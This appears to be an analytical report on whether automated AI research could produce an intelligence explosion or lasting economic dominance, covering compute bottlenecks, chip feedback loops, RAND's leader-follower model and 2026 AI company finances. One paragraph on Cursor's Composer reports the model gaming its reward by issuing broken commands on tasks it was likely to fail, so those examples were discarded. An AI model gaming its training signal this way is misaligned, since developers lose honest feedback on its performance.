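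Both versions start from the fact that companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute as it became much cheaper relative to wages. In one version, this looks like substitution toward the cheaper input. The other also accounts for the rapid growth of training runs. If the price of a calculation halves while the largest training runs become ten times as big, an experiment at 1% of that scale costs five times as much as before. On this view, companies spent more on experiments even as each one became more expensive, which suggests that companies could not do without them.

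Neither estimate is reliable. When Whitfill and Wu use only the years from 2020, they have 16 observations and the raw-compute estimate falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. When they calculate compute prices differently, it falls to 0.89, which would make labor and compute complements. The frontier-experiment estimate stays near or below zero in every check, but it depends on a weak assumption about research compute. Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction does not matter much, but they say this estimate could be badly wrong if the fraction changed over time.

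Later figures suggest that the fraction was too low, at least for some companies. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final training runs made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. OpenAI would then have spent about nine times as much on its other research compute as on final training runs. For the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares are 12.3% and 22.6%. Part of the difference probably comes from definitions, since Denain and Wu count a training run as final only if it produced a released model.

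The raw-compute version has better data. But if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should not change the estimate, and adding it reverses the estimate. This slightly favors a bottleneck, though 27 observations from four companies are weak evidence.

### How high the ceiling is

Skeptics of a software explosion have also used elasticities from other industries. One study of American manufacturing estimated the elasticity between labor and capital at 0.7. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculates what such figures would mean for AI research, assuming equal weights and a fixed amount of compute.

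| Elasticity of substitution | Highest possible pace of software progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | 102 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | no ceiling |

The economic estimates of the elasticity that Davidson cites range from about 0.45 to 0.87. He argues that they are too low for AI research, mainly because he finds it hard to believe the ceilings they imply on how much extra researchers could speed up progress. At an elasticity of 0.5, an unlimited supply of researchers far smarter than any human could only double the pace. Davidson thinks such researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop unpromising ones early and speed up every part of the code, whereas a washing machine factory has few such options. He finds a ceiling below a tenfold speedup implausible and one below thirtyfold somewhat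 implausible, so he puts the elasticity between 0.83 and 1. This range is a judgment informed by conversations with AI researchers, and Davidson accepts that a skeptic could simply believe in a low ceiling.

Davidson also gives several reasons to distrust the borrowed figures:

- They come from settings in which the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude.
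- They measure the effect of more workers and leave out smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.
- Most of them cover short periods. Over longer periods businesses find new ways to use an abundant input, and long-run economic growth fits an elasticity of about 1. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganize research in days or weeks.
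- A developer needs only one way of improving AI that does not depend on large experiments, such as better tools around existing models.

Davidson also argues that the number of experiments can grow even if the supply of chips is fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability and twice as many automated researchers. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort, whatever the elasticity of substitution between them, so an explosion again requires only that r be above 1.

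This reply fails if useful experiments have to keep up with the largest models. More efficient algorithms make the largest models more capable too, so a developer with a fixed stock of chips can still run only the same number of experiments near that level. Davidson answers that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world can therefore run fewer experiments near the frontier than it could ten years ago, yet software progress has not slowed. But a single developer can avoid this shortage by raising its research budget along with its training budget. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute in 2024, not counting final training runs. That would pay for 900 experiments, each costing 1% of the total for those final runs. The past decade may therefore be weak evidence of what happens when a developer runs short of large experiments.

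Davidson concludes that compute would probably not hold back a software explosion until its later stages. If the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is 0.83, having 100 times as much labor with the same compute makes research 6 times as fast, and having 100,000 times as much makes it 20 times as fast. At an elasticity of 1, the same increases in labor make research 10 times and 316 times as fast.

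But a developer might reach the later stages almost immediately. If Chan and colleagues are right about how many automated researchers OpenAI's chips could run, full automation would multiply OpenAI's research labor by thousands. With 10,000 times as much labor, research would be 100 times as fast at an elasticity of 1, and 15 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.83, already about half the ceiling. A 15-fold speedup would still be an enormous change, but further gains in software would add less and less speed, while more chips would help a lot.

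Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware, despite any bottleneck.

### Learning from small experiments

Much of this disagreement would disappear if researchers could reliably use small experiments to predict what will work in large models. They can already do this to some extent by training a series of small models, plotting how their errors fall as compute increases, and extending the curve to a much larger model. Chan and colleagues note that such predictions already work from very small scales and could plausibly improve with more research.

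If experiments at a thousandth of full scale were informative enough, a developer could run a thousand times as many with the same compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a one-time gain like this does not change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. To change them, automated researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments as the largest models grew.

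Small experiments can also mislead. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, performs much better than older designs with a lot of training compute, but only slightly better with little. Researchers who tested the transformer only on small models could have badly underestimated it.

The same pattern creates a different problem, because a developer may be unable to use a good algorithm even after finding it. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which

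capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, better algorithms raise capability until A reaches 100, and further discoveries do nothing until the developer can afford a larger training run. But researchers may have found so many algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that suit it.

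Experiments inside AI companies could help settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly assigned amounts of labor and compute. They propose using AI labor because human researchers would be expensive. A company could also increase AI labor a hundredfold, enough to reach the range in which different elasticities lead to very different results. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. This survey would be cheaper still, but a doubling is too small a change to provide much evidence about an explosion.

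Time may also limit automated research, and neither labor nor today's chips can replace it. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that many steps in a training run or experiment have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a developer run more experiments at once, but each experiment still takes just as long unless the chips get faster or the method improves. Automated researchers also have to spend time dividing up the work and combining their results.

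Trammell still expects automated research to produce an explosion, but argues that its timing depends on how quickly developers get better at working in parallel. If they improve more slowly than their supply of labor and compute grows, the explosion is slower, and if they improve slowly enough, it does not happen. Such limits would shrink the advantage of having more researchers or more chips.

### Three feedback loops

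The analysis so far holds the stock of chips fixed, but AI systems could also relieve a shortage of compute by helping to make more and better chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, which differ in what AI systems improve and in how long each round takes.

| | Software | Chip design | Chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI takes over | Research and engineering at AI developers | Research at companies that design chips, make them or build the equipment for making them | Mining, construction and factory work |
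| Main delay in each round | About three months to train a new model | Many months to change production and make a stock of new chips | Years to build new factories |
| Capital needed | Little beyond the chips a developer already has | Refitted production lines and a new generation of chips | New factories, robots, raw materials and energy |
| Chance that the loop speeds itself up | About 50% | About 65% | About 80% |

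The chances are rough estimates and leave out human obstacles such as regulation. "Little beyond the chips a developer already has" can still mean a lot of compute, since OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI. The delay in the software loop may also be growing, as Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. It expects runs to stop lengthening at around nine months, because longer ones would not make economic sense.

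Forethought expects AI systems to take over the software loop first, then chip design, then chip production. Software research is entirely digital, and AI developers have detailed data on their own work. Chip design is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from experienced engineers to their apprentices, and testing new hardware requires physical experiments. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

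The slower loops are still more likely to speed themselves up once they are running. Historically, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has led to about five doublings of the computation a dollar buys. Forethought expects doubling intellectual labor alone to produce a smaller gain, but still more than one doubling. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many factories and robots, as long as materials don't run out. If the robots also improve, output more than doubles.

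The gains from these loops would combine, since software research would continue while AI systems worked on chips. Forethought gives the combination of software and chip design, which it calls an "AI-technology" explosion, a 75% chance of speeding up. It gives the combination of all three loops, a "full-stack" explosion, a 90% chance. It also estimates, very roughly, that before reaching physical limits, software could raise effective compute a trillionfold, chip design a further millionfold, and chip production a further 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth.

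A weak software loop therefore does not rule out an intelligence explosion. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a rapid software explosion slows after roughly a thousandfold improvement, and slower explosions driven by hardware follow. In another, software and chip design together are too weak to accelerate progress. In that case, a full-stack explosion begins at about the pace of progress in the early 2020s and takes much longer to become fast.

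### When self-improvement needs investment

The two hardware loops combine self-improvement with heavy investment. AI systems do the research, but their discoveries have no effect until someone pays to put them into hardware. A developer can install better software on the chips it already owns, but it has to buy better chips. If AI systems design a chip that is twice as fast, a developer with a million old chips increases its compute by 20% if it can afford 100,000 new ones, and triples it if it can afford a million. Two developers with equal access to the design could therefore end up with very different amounts of compute.

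The extra compute then goes back into research by paying for experiments and running more automated researchers. Cunningham and colleagues extend their model to include this effect, treating output as either a whole economy's production or a single company's revenue. In their model, progress accelerates by itself if the combined strength of three kinds of loop is greater than 1:

- AI systems improve software, which makes better AI systems.
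- AI systems raise income, which pays for more training compute and data.
- Better software makes AI systems more capable, which raises income and pays for the compute that further research uses.

For example, loops with invented strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 would each fade out alone, but their combined strength of 1.1 would be enough to sustain an explosion. The research and spending routes therefore overlap. A developer's research loop could be too weak to sustain an explosion by itself but strong enough once income from its models paid for more compute. A developer that kept its best systems secret might earn less from them and so lose some of this advantage.

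Growth of this kind would probably take years. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy in which AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and find that growth becomes explosive within six years. That is fast for an economy, but it gives rivals more time to respond than a software explosion lasting months.

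The hardware loops would also involve more companies and countries. Forethought expects a software explosion to happen first in the United States and to concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. If progress also depended on better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share that power, because their companies are essential to chipmaking. A full-stack explosion could favor China and the Gulf states, which have strong industrial bases and fewer regulatory obstacles to building quickly. An American developer with the best automated researchers might then depend on other countries for hardware.

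## How spending alone could compound into dominance

Sytsma's RAND study, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models when a lead in AI would leave a follower permanently behind. Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion is sufficient for lasting economic dominance but not necessary, because two slower loops can also produce it. In the deployment flywheel, wider use of AI yields learning that improves the AI, which leads to still wider use. In the hardware-reinvestment loop, income from AI buys hardware, which raises capability and then income again.

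### Three gaps

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, which can be single countries or blocs. Income per person in each is

income = k^α × [X × (1 + ηa)]^(1−α)

Here X is the quality of technology, a is the number of AI workers per human worker, and η (eta) is one AI worker's output relative to a human's. k is all other capital, such as buildings and machines, and α is its share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. Human and AI labor add together, so AI can fully replace people.

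Three gaps drive the competition. Δx is the gap in technology (X), Δz is the gap in deployment (1 + ηa), and Δh is the gap in the hardware available to run AI. Each is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so it is 0 when the two are level and 0.69 when the leader has twice as much. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so going from 0.69 to 1.39 turns a twofold lead into a fourfold one.

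The gaps change over time as follows:

dΔx/dt = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

dΔh/dt = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

The income gap, Δy, equals Δx + Δz while hardware is plentiful, if other capital adjusts quickly. If other capital adjusts slowly, only 70% of a new lead in technology or deployment shows up in income at first, and the rest follows as the leader builds more capital.

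| Symbol | What it measures | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | How fast the technology gap closes (negative) or widens (positive) by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
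| β | How much a lead in deployment improves the leader's technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much a lead in technology widens the leader's deployment | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much a lead in income speeds up the leader's hardware building | 0.003 to 0.1 |

These are all annual rates, and λ and β here are unrelated to the exponents in Jones's research equation. A λx of −0.14 means that a technology gap halves in five years if nothing sustains it. If β is 0.2 and the leader deploys twice as much AI as the follower, learning adds 0.2 × ln 2 ≈ 0.14 to the technology gap each year, so the leader's technology pulls ahead by about 15% a year before any catching up by the follower.

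The "min" and "max" terms describe scarce hardware. An economy learns only from AI that it runs, so the leader's effective lead in deployment can't exceed its lead in hardware.

### The deployment flywheel

Suppose the head start is over and hardware is plentiful. The first two equations become

dΔx/dt = λx·Δx + β·Δz

dΔz/dt = ρ·Δx + λz·Δz

and the hardware gap no longer affects them. If there is no self-improvement, λx and λz are both negative, so each gap would close by itself. Now start with a deployment gap of 1. Learning widens the technology gap until catching up cancels it out, at Δx = β/(−λx). By the same reasoning, each unit of technology gap supports ρ/(−λz) units of deployment gap. After one trip around the loop, a deployment gap of 1 therefore supports a gap of βρ/(λx·λz). The lead grows if this is more than 1, or

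βρ > λx·λz

*Decisive Economic Advantage* illustrates the flywheel with a hypothetical case in which all three gaps would close quickly on their own (λx = λz = λh = −0.2, a half-life of about 3.5 years), but the links between them are very strong (β = ρ = 0.9, μ = 0.1). The left side of the condition is 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, so the condition is easily met and the lead grows. Its long-run growth rate g solves (g − λx)(g − λz) = βρ, which gives g = 0.7, so the gap doubles about once a year. This doubling time, like the other doubling times and half-lives below, is calculated here from the paper's values.

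A leader that starts 10% ahead is then 21% ahead after one doubling, about twice as far along as the follower after three, and about 21 times as far along after five. But hardware would not stay plentiful for long. With μ = 0.1, the hardware gap would settle at about a fifth of the deployment gap, so the leader would run short of chips to support its lead.

### The hardware-reinvestment loop

When hardware limits deployment, the effective deployment gap equals the hardware gap. With quickly adjusting capital, the income gap is Δx + Δh, and the equations become

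dΔx/dt = λx·Δx + β·Δh

dΔh/dt = μ·Δx + (λh + μ)·Δh

The symbol μ appears twice because better technology and more hardware both raise income, and the leader spends part of that income on hardware. A hardware gap of 1 supports a technology gap of β/(−λx). Each unit of technology gap supports μ/(−(λh + μ)) units of hardware gap. The lead grows if the product is more than 1:

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

This derivation requires λh + μ to be negative. If μ is larger than the rate at which the hardware gap closes, the gap becomes self-reinforcing and the lead grows anyway.

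In the flywheel case, βμ is 0.09 and λx(λh + μ) is 0.02, so the lead still grows, but the gap takes about 4.5 years to double. The "stable gap" case has weaker links (λ = −0.15 for all three gaps, β = 0.2, ρ = 0.4, μ = 0.05). With these values, βμ is 0.01 and λx(λh + μ) is 0.015, so the two economies converge. A third case, the "scaling wall", represents AI that no longer improves much.

| | Scaling wall | Stable gap | Flywheel |
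|---|---|---|---|
| λx, λz and λh | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.2 |
| β | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| ρ | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| μ | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Gap when hardware is plentiful | halves every 4 years | doubles every 5 years | doubles every year |
| Gap when hardware is scarce | halves every 3 years | halves every 32 years | doubles every 4.5 years |

The stable gap depends on scarce hardware. With plentiful hardware it satisfies the flywheel condition, since βρ (0.08) exceeds λx·λz (0.0225). The stable gap is also close to the threshold, so raising β and μ by 20% each turns very slow convergence into very slow divergence. The difference would be too small to notice over twenty years, so how fast a lead grows may matter more than whether it grows at all.

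Sytsma calls scarce hardware a possible "moat" protecting the leader. In these three cases, though, the leader is never better off with scarce hardware than with plentiful hardware. Scarcity protects a lead only in that a poorer rival cannot buy its way past the shortage. In the shorter essay *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma argues that efficiency gains like DeepSeek's can close a gap in capability without closing the gap in infrastructure. Sytsma also argues that China's capacity to build and deploy at large scale could give it an advantage even without the best models.

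The essay also argues that the loop can sustain itself even if technology spreads relatively freely. The stronger the learning effect (β), the faster the copying it can withstand. With the flywheel case's other values, divergence stops once λx falls below −0.9, when rivals close half of any technology gap in about nine months. If β is only 0.2, divergence stops even when rivals take 3.5 years to close half the gap.

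### What self-improvement adds

If λx is positive, the technology gap widens by itself. Since λz is always negative, the product λx·λz is then negative, and any flywheel, however weak, exceeds it. The hardware condition is also met throughout the simulated ranges. Sytsma therefore finds an intelligence explosion sufficient for dominance.

That result depends on how the model represents an explosion. λx describes the gap between two economies, and a positive value already means that the leader gains more from its better technology than the follower can copy. λx can stay negative if rivals share the explosion, so the model doesn't show that every intelligence explosion has a winner.

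A positive λx can also be far milder than an intelligence explosion. The study illustrates an intelligence explosion with a λx of 0.1, at which the technology gap alone would take seven years to double. The illustration also sets μ at 0.15, which is above the simulated range and large enough to make the hardware gap self-reinforcing. With scarce hardware, the gap in this illustration would double about every six years even if λx were −0.1.

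The upper limit for λx, 0.5, comes from Forethought's work on automated research. Recent software has doubled in efficiency about every six months, a growth rate of roughly 1.4 a year. Sytsma assumes that automation makes this four times as fast for the leader, that half of software progress matters for the economy, and that a quarter of the resulting advantage survives copying. This gives

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53,

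which Sytsma rounds down. But this calculation gives the speed at which a gap opens, whereas λx multiplies the gap that already exists. The two agree only when the gap is 1, a ratio of about 2.7. For larger gaps the model makes the leader pull away much faster than the calculation supports. Starting from a gap of 1, a steady 0.5 a year brings the gap to 6 after ten years, and a λx of 0.5 brings it to 148.

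### The simulations

Nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters, so RAND ran the model 4,000 times, drawing each value uniformly at random from its range. The runs covered head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months and both fast and slow capital, and each lasted 20 simulated years. RAND based the ranges for λz and λh partly on the spread of smartphones and the time it takes to build chip factories and data centers. It had no comparable evidence for β and ρ, whose effects it calls "entirely without empirical precedent."

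About 21% of the runs converge and the other 79% diverge, many of them very slowly. Sytsma therefore also counts the runs in which the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's by year 20. If the two start level, this requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. With that lead, investing 10% of its income in AI hardware would mean spending ten times the follower's entire income on it each year. Among the runs that diverge without reaching a 100-fold gap, the leader's income averages only 1.3 times the follower's at the end.

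Of the 2,024 runs that reach a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) have a positive λx. Sytsma attributes another 80 (4%) to hardware reinvestment and two to the flywheel. These percentages depend heavily on the range for λx, so they don't establish that dominance without self-improvement is very unlikely. The range runs from −0.30 to 0.50, which makes about five in eight draws positive by construction. The table estimates how the outcomes divide based on that proportion.

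| | λx negative | λx positive | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | about 1,500 | about 2,500 | 4,000 |
| Converge | about 840 | 0 | about 840 |
| Diverge, but by less than 100-fold | about 570 | about 560 | about 1,130 |
| Reach a 100-fold gap | 82 | 1,942 | 2,024 |

About 5% of the runs without self-improvement reach a 100-fold gap, compared with about 78% of those with it. This comparison is more informative than the 96%, which would have been lower if RAND had sampled fewer positive values. None of these figures is a real-world probability, and the study presents its results as a map of possibilities.

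The flywheel wins only twice because growing deployment almost always outruns the hardware that the leader can add. The hardware condition then decides the outcome, and slightly under half of the draws with a negative λx satisfy it. The flywheel condition is easier to meet, since about 86% of the same draws satisfy it, by a calculation from the sampled ranges. A leader might therefore start to pull ahead through learning from deployment but would have to sustain its lead through investment.

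Head starts and capital mainly affect how large the gap becomes. With fast capital, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raises the share of runs with 100-fold gaps from 46% to 62%, while the share that converge stays near 20%. Slow capital makes 100-fold gaps less common because the leader turns its technology into income more slowly. Gaps that arise without self-improvement take longer to become extreme, with a median of about 14.5 years, compared with 10 years for those with self-improvement.

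### Trying to stop the leader

*Decisive Economic Advantage* also tests what a follower could do. RAND reruns the simulations that reached a 100-fold gap, changing the parameters from the point when the leader's income was five times the follower's. "Full-stack denial" represents measures such as restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and the supplies it needs to expand. At medium strength, it cuts β and μ by 20%, raises τ by 40%, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. "Ecosystem containment" uses standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. At medium strength, it cuts β by 10% and ρ by 20% and lowers λz by 0.02.

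The table shows how often each policy averts the 100-fold gap by year 20.

| Policy | Strength | No explosion (λx negative) | Explosion (λx positive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 30.1% | 3.0% |
| | Medium | 67.5% | 6.2% |
| | Strong | 92.8% | 11.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| | Medium | 14.5% | 0.6% |
| | Strong | 19.3% | 0.8% |

Denial works against the hardware loop because it weakens several links at once. In the flywheel case with scarce hardware, medium denial lowers βμ from 0.09 to about 0.058 and raises λx(λh + μ) from 0.02 to about 0.034. Because βμ is still the larger of the two, the lead keeps growing, but it takes nearly 13 years to double instead of 4.5. Containment has less effect because it mostly acts on ρ, which does not appear in the hardware condition.

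Denial does poorly against self-improvement partly because the assumed change is small. Medium denial lowers λx by 0.04, while the positive draws run up to 0.5, so in most of them the technology gap keeps widening by itself. If automated research needs large amounts of compute for experiments, cutting off chips might slow it far more than this, but the test does not cover that possibility. The results without an explosion come from only about 80 runs.

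Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the explosion cases, where strong denial succeeds about a quarter of the time if it begins early and less than half as often if it begins at a fivefold gap. Without an explosion, however, strong denial works three times as often as weak denial at that same gap, and starting it somewhat later makes little difference.

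In the test, the follower weakens the leader, whereas under American export controls the country that leads in chips holds back a rival. A follower could impose full-stack denial only if it or its allies controlled something the leader needed and could not soon replace.

### How much deployment teaches

OpenAI describes both loops as part of its business. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), writes that "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation", and reports that compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. In *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), OpenAI also describes the flywheel, and lists real-world feedback alongside revenue as a gain from wider adoption. These accounts show that the company is trying to run the loops, but not how strong the loops are or whether they widen its lead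 over rivals running the same ones.

The learning effect, β, is the easiest link to check. Meta tried to improve the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger by repeatedly retraining its models on conversations with users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of these models. Meta released eight of them to the public, and seven of those increased how much people used the characters in week-long randomized comparisons. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth of engagement and 19.4% in depth.

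Learning from deployment therefore works, at least for keeping people chatting. But the main training signal came from paid annotators comparing responses, because data on users' own behavior were noisy. A developer that is behind can hire annotators too. If most of the benefit comes from annotators, a hundred times as many users produces much less than a hundred times as much learning.

The coding company Cursor relies on its users more directly, retraining its model Composer on their reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a test against the previous model, the share of edits that users kept rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The model also learned to exploit the scoring. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued a broken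 command, so the model began issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail.

Neither company tested whether a developer with more users improves faster than one with fewer, which is the most important question for the flywheel. Web search offers a closer comparison. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used Bing's internal records to estimate how its results improve as it handles more queries. The gains were logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in data helped by about the same amount. With access to Google's data, Bing would raise the share of results that users click on from 23.5% to 24.8%. In their simulations, the feedback from more queries to better results barely changed either company's market share. They call this part of their work more speculative than the rest.

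The RAND cases assume much stronger learning than the evidence from search suggests. Google has about eight times Bing's share of the market that Allcott and colleagues studied. In RAND's model, an eightfold lead in deployment that lasted long enough would produce a technology lead of 8^(β/−λx), which is about 1.5-fold in the scaling wall case, 16-fold in the stable gap case and 11,600-fold in the flywheel case. By comparison, Bing's click rate would improve by a factor of only 1.06. Clicks are an imperfect measure of technology, and search is a mature product, so AI developers may well have more to learn from their users. Using an agent for long tasks, for instance, could reveal mistakes that no test would. Still, a β of 0.9 looks extreme, as do many of the values that RAND sampled.

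### If people remain necessary

The model assumes that one AI worker, adjusted for productivity, can always replace one human worker. An appendix to *Decisive Economic Advantage* relaxes this assumption and finds that dominance remains possible. It replaces the sum 1 + ηa with

[1 + (ηa)^ε]^(1/ε), where ε = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity of substitution between human and AI labor.

Suppose an economy has ten times as much AI labor as human labor, then doubles its AI labor. If AI can perfectly replace people, total effective labor rises by 91%. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between AI and human labor, is 2, it rises by 73%, which would slow the loops somewhat. But if σ is 0.5, it rises by only 5%. According to the appendix, the effect of imperfect replacement fades as AI labor becomes abundant, but this is true only if σ is above 1. Below 1, the supply of human labor limits output,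 and a huge lead in deployment brings in little extra income unless better technology also makes people more productive.

If AI fully replaces labor, the hardware loop could be stronger than the simulations suggest. For ordinary capital, Sytsma assumes that both economies save the same share of income, so the capital gap moves toward the income gap at the rate at which capital wears out. If chips behave the same way and a fifth of them wear out each year, μ = 0.2 and λh = −0.2. The right side of the hardware condition is then zero, so any learning from deployment is enough for the lead to grow. The growth could be slow, though, since with β = 0.05 and λx = −0.2 the gap takes about 17 years to double.

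Spending could compound into dominance if AI did all the work, because doubling the hardware would then double the leader's income, however much hardware the leader already had. In most economies, by contrast, adding machines without adding people to use them brings smaller and smaller gains, which helps poorer countries catch up. The case for dominance through spending therefore depends heavily on how much human work AI can take over.

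### Gaps without limits

The model is also linear, so a gap ten times as large produces ten times as much feedback, and followers never try harder or find copying easier as they fall behind. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up sped up as the gap widened, the gap would become very large but would not grow forever. Its size would depend on how strongly followers respond, which the study does not estimate.

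The range for λx excludes fast copying. At its lower end, −0.30, rivals need 2.3 years to close half of a technology gap. Sytsma derives that figure from how quickly the value of ordinary research fades, about 15% a year, but AI may spread considerably faster. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues note in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) that cheaper open models have often replicated the best proprietary ones in less than a year.

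Even a leader with ever more compute might not stay ahead in ways that matter economically. Fogelson and colleagues prove that if a measure of performance has an upper limit, two developers eventually converge on it even if one's compute grows exponentially faster. If a measure has no limit, the gap still eventually closes when the measure grows more slowly than roughly the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The leader stays ahead on measures that grow faster.

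Suppose two developers start with a 10% error rate on some task, and halving it takes 90 times as much compute, the figure Fogelson and colleagues give for a common scaling law. The leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year and the follower's threefold. The gap in their accuracy is 1.6 percentage points after ten years and 0.3 after twenty. But the follower makes about 6 times as many errors as the leader after ten years and about 41 times as many after twenty.

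How much extra accuracy is worth depends on the work. A business that uses AI to sort its mail would pay little more for 99.99% accuracy than for 99.7%, but one that wants AI to run a project for months without a serious mistake might pay a great deal more. RAND's model treats all work like the long project, since a given increase in the technology gap always raises the income gap by the same amount. If much of the economy is more like sorting mail, the leader earns less from its better models and has less to reinvest.

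### Economies and firms

RAND's results are about economies and don't carry over easily to companies. For example, the range for μ comes from national spending. Its lower end corresponds to 0.3% of output, near recent worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, and its upper end to 10%, comparable to a wartime mobilization. A company can spend far more than its income if investors expect it to succeed. OpenAI names private capital and commercial partnerships alongside revenue as sources of funding. Investors can also finance a company that has fallen behind, which weakens the link between a company's current income and the hardware it can buy later.

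Customers can switch between companies more easily than workers and factories can move between countries. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models competition between developers that invest in different abilities to win head-to-head comparisons. When investment has diminishing returns, a developer that is behind can gain more from extra investment than one in front, and their performance can converge. The paper uses data from LM Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, and OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. It finds that developers improve most in the areas where they trail. The top of the rankings has become more crowded, and usage has spread across more developers.

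The model also omits options that real countries have. A follower could raise its income by renting the leader's AI systems, but the model includes no trade in AI services. Allies could pool their chips and markets against a leader that was pulling away.

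## How large a lead money can buy one developer

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $17 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, and had about $895 billion in future spending commitments. Even sums this large may not let one company outspend all the others, because its rivals can raise money from the same investors and rent the same kinds of chips. The lead a developer can buy depends on how much more compute it gets than its rivals and how long they would need to make up the difference with better software.

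### Revenue, losses and commitments

Anthropic published these figures shortly before it first sold shares to the public. In *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) reports that revenue grew 47% over the previous quarter while operating costs grew 65%, turning an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blames short-term compute contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year deals. Most of its $895 billion in commitments is for compute and infrastructure, and the total equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The total excludes another $150–175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

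OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from press reports. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) describes the third-quarter results in the table.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth over the second quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | profit of about $2.5 billion | loss of $10.9 billion |
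| Money available | $146.6 billion in September, plus $119.5 billion raised in November | about $130 billion |
| Planned spending | $895 billion in long-term commitments | about $50 billion on compute in 2026 |

The companies may not adjust their figures in the same way. Anthropic's figure leaves out stock-based pay and $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts OpenAI's operating loss at $13.5 billion, presumably before adjustments.

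Anthropic and OpenAI also count revenue differently. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that when Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic counts the whole sale as its own revenue. OpenAI has received no share of Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models since April 2026. In 2025, these cloud sales made up 20–25% of Anthropic's revenue from running models. Subtracting a quarter of Anthropic's latest revenue to exclude them would leave about $13 billion, still more than OpenAI's.

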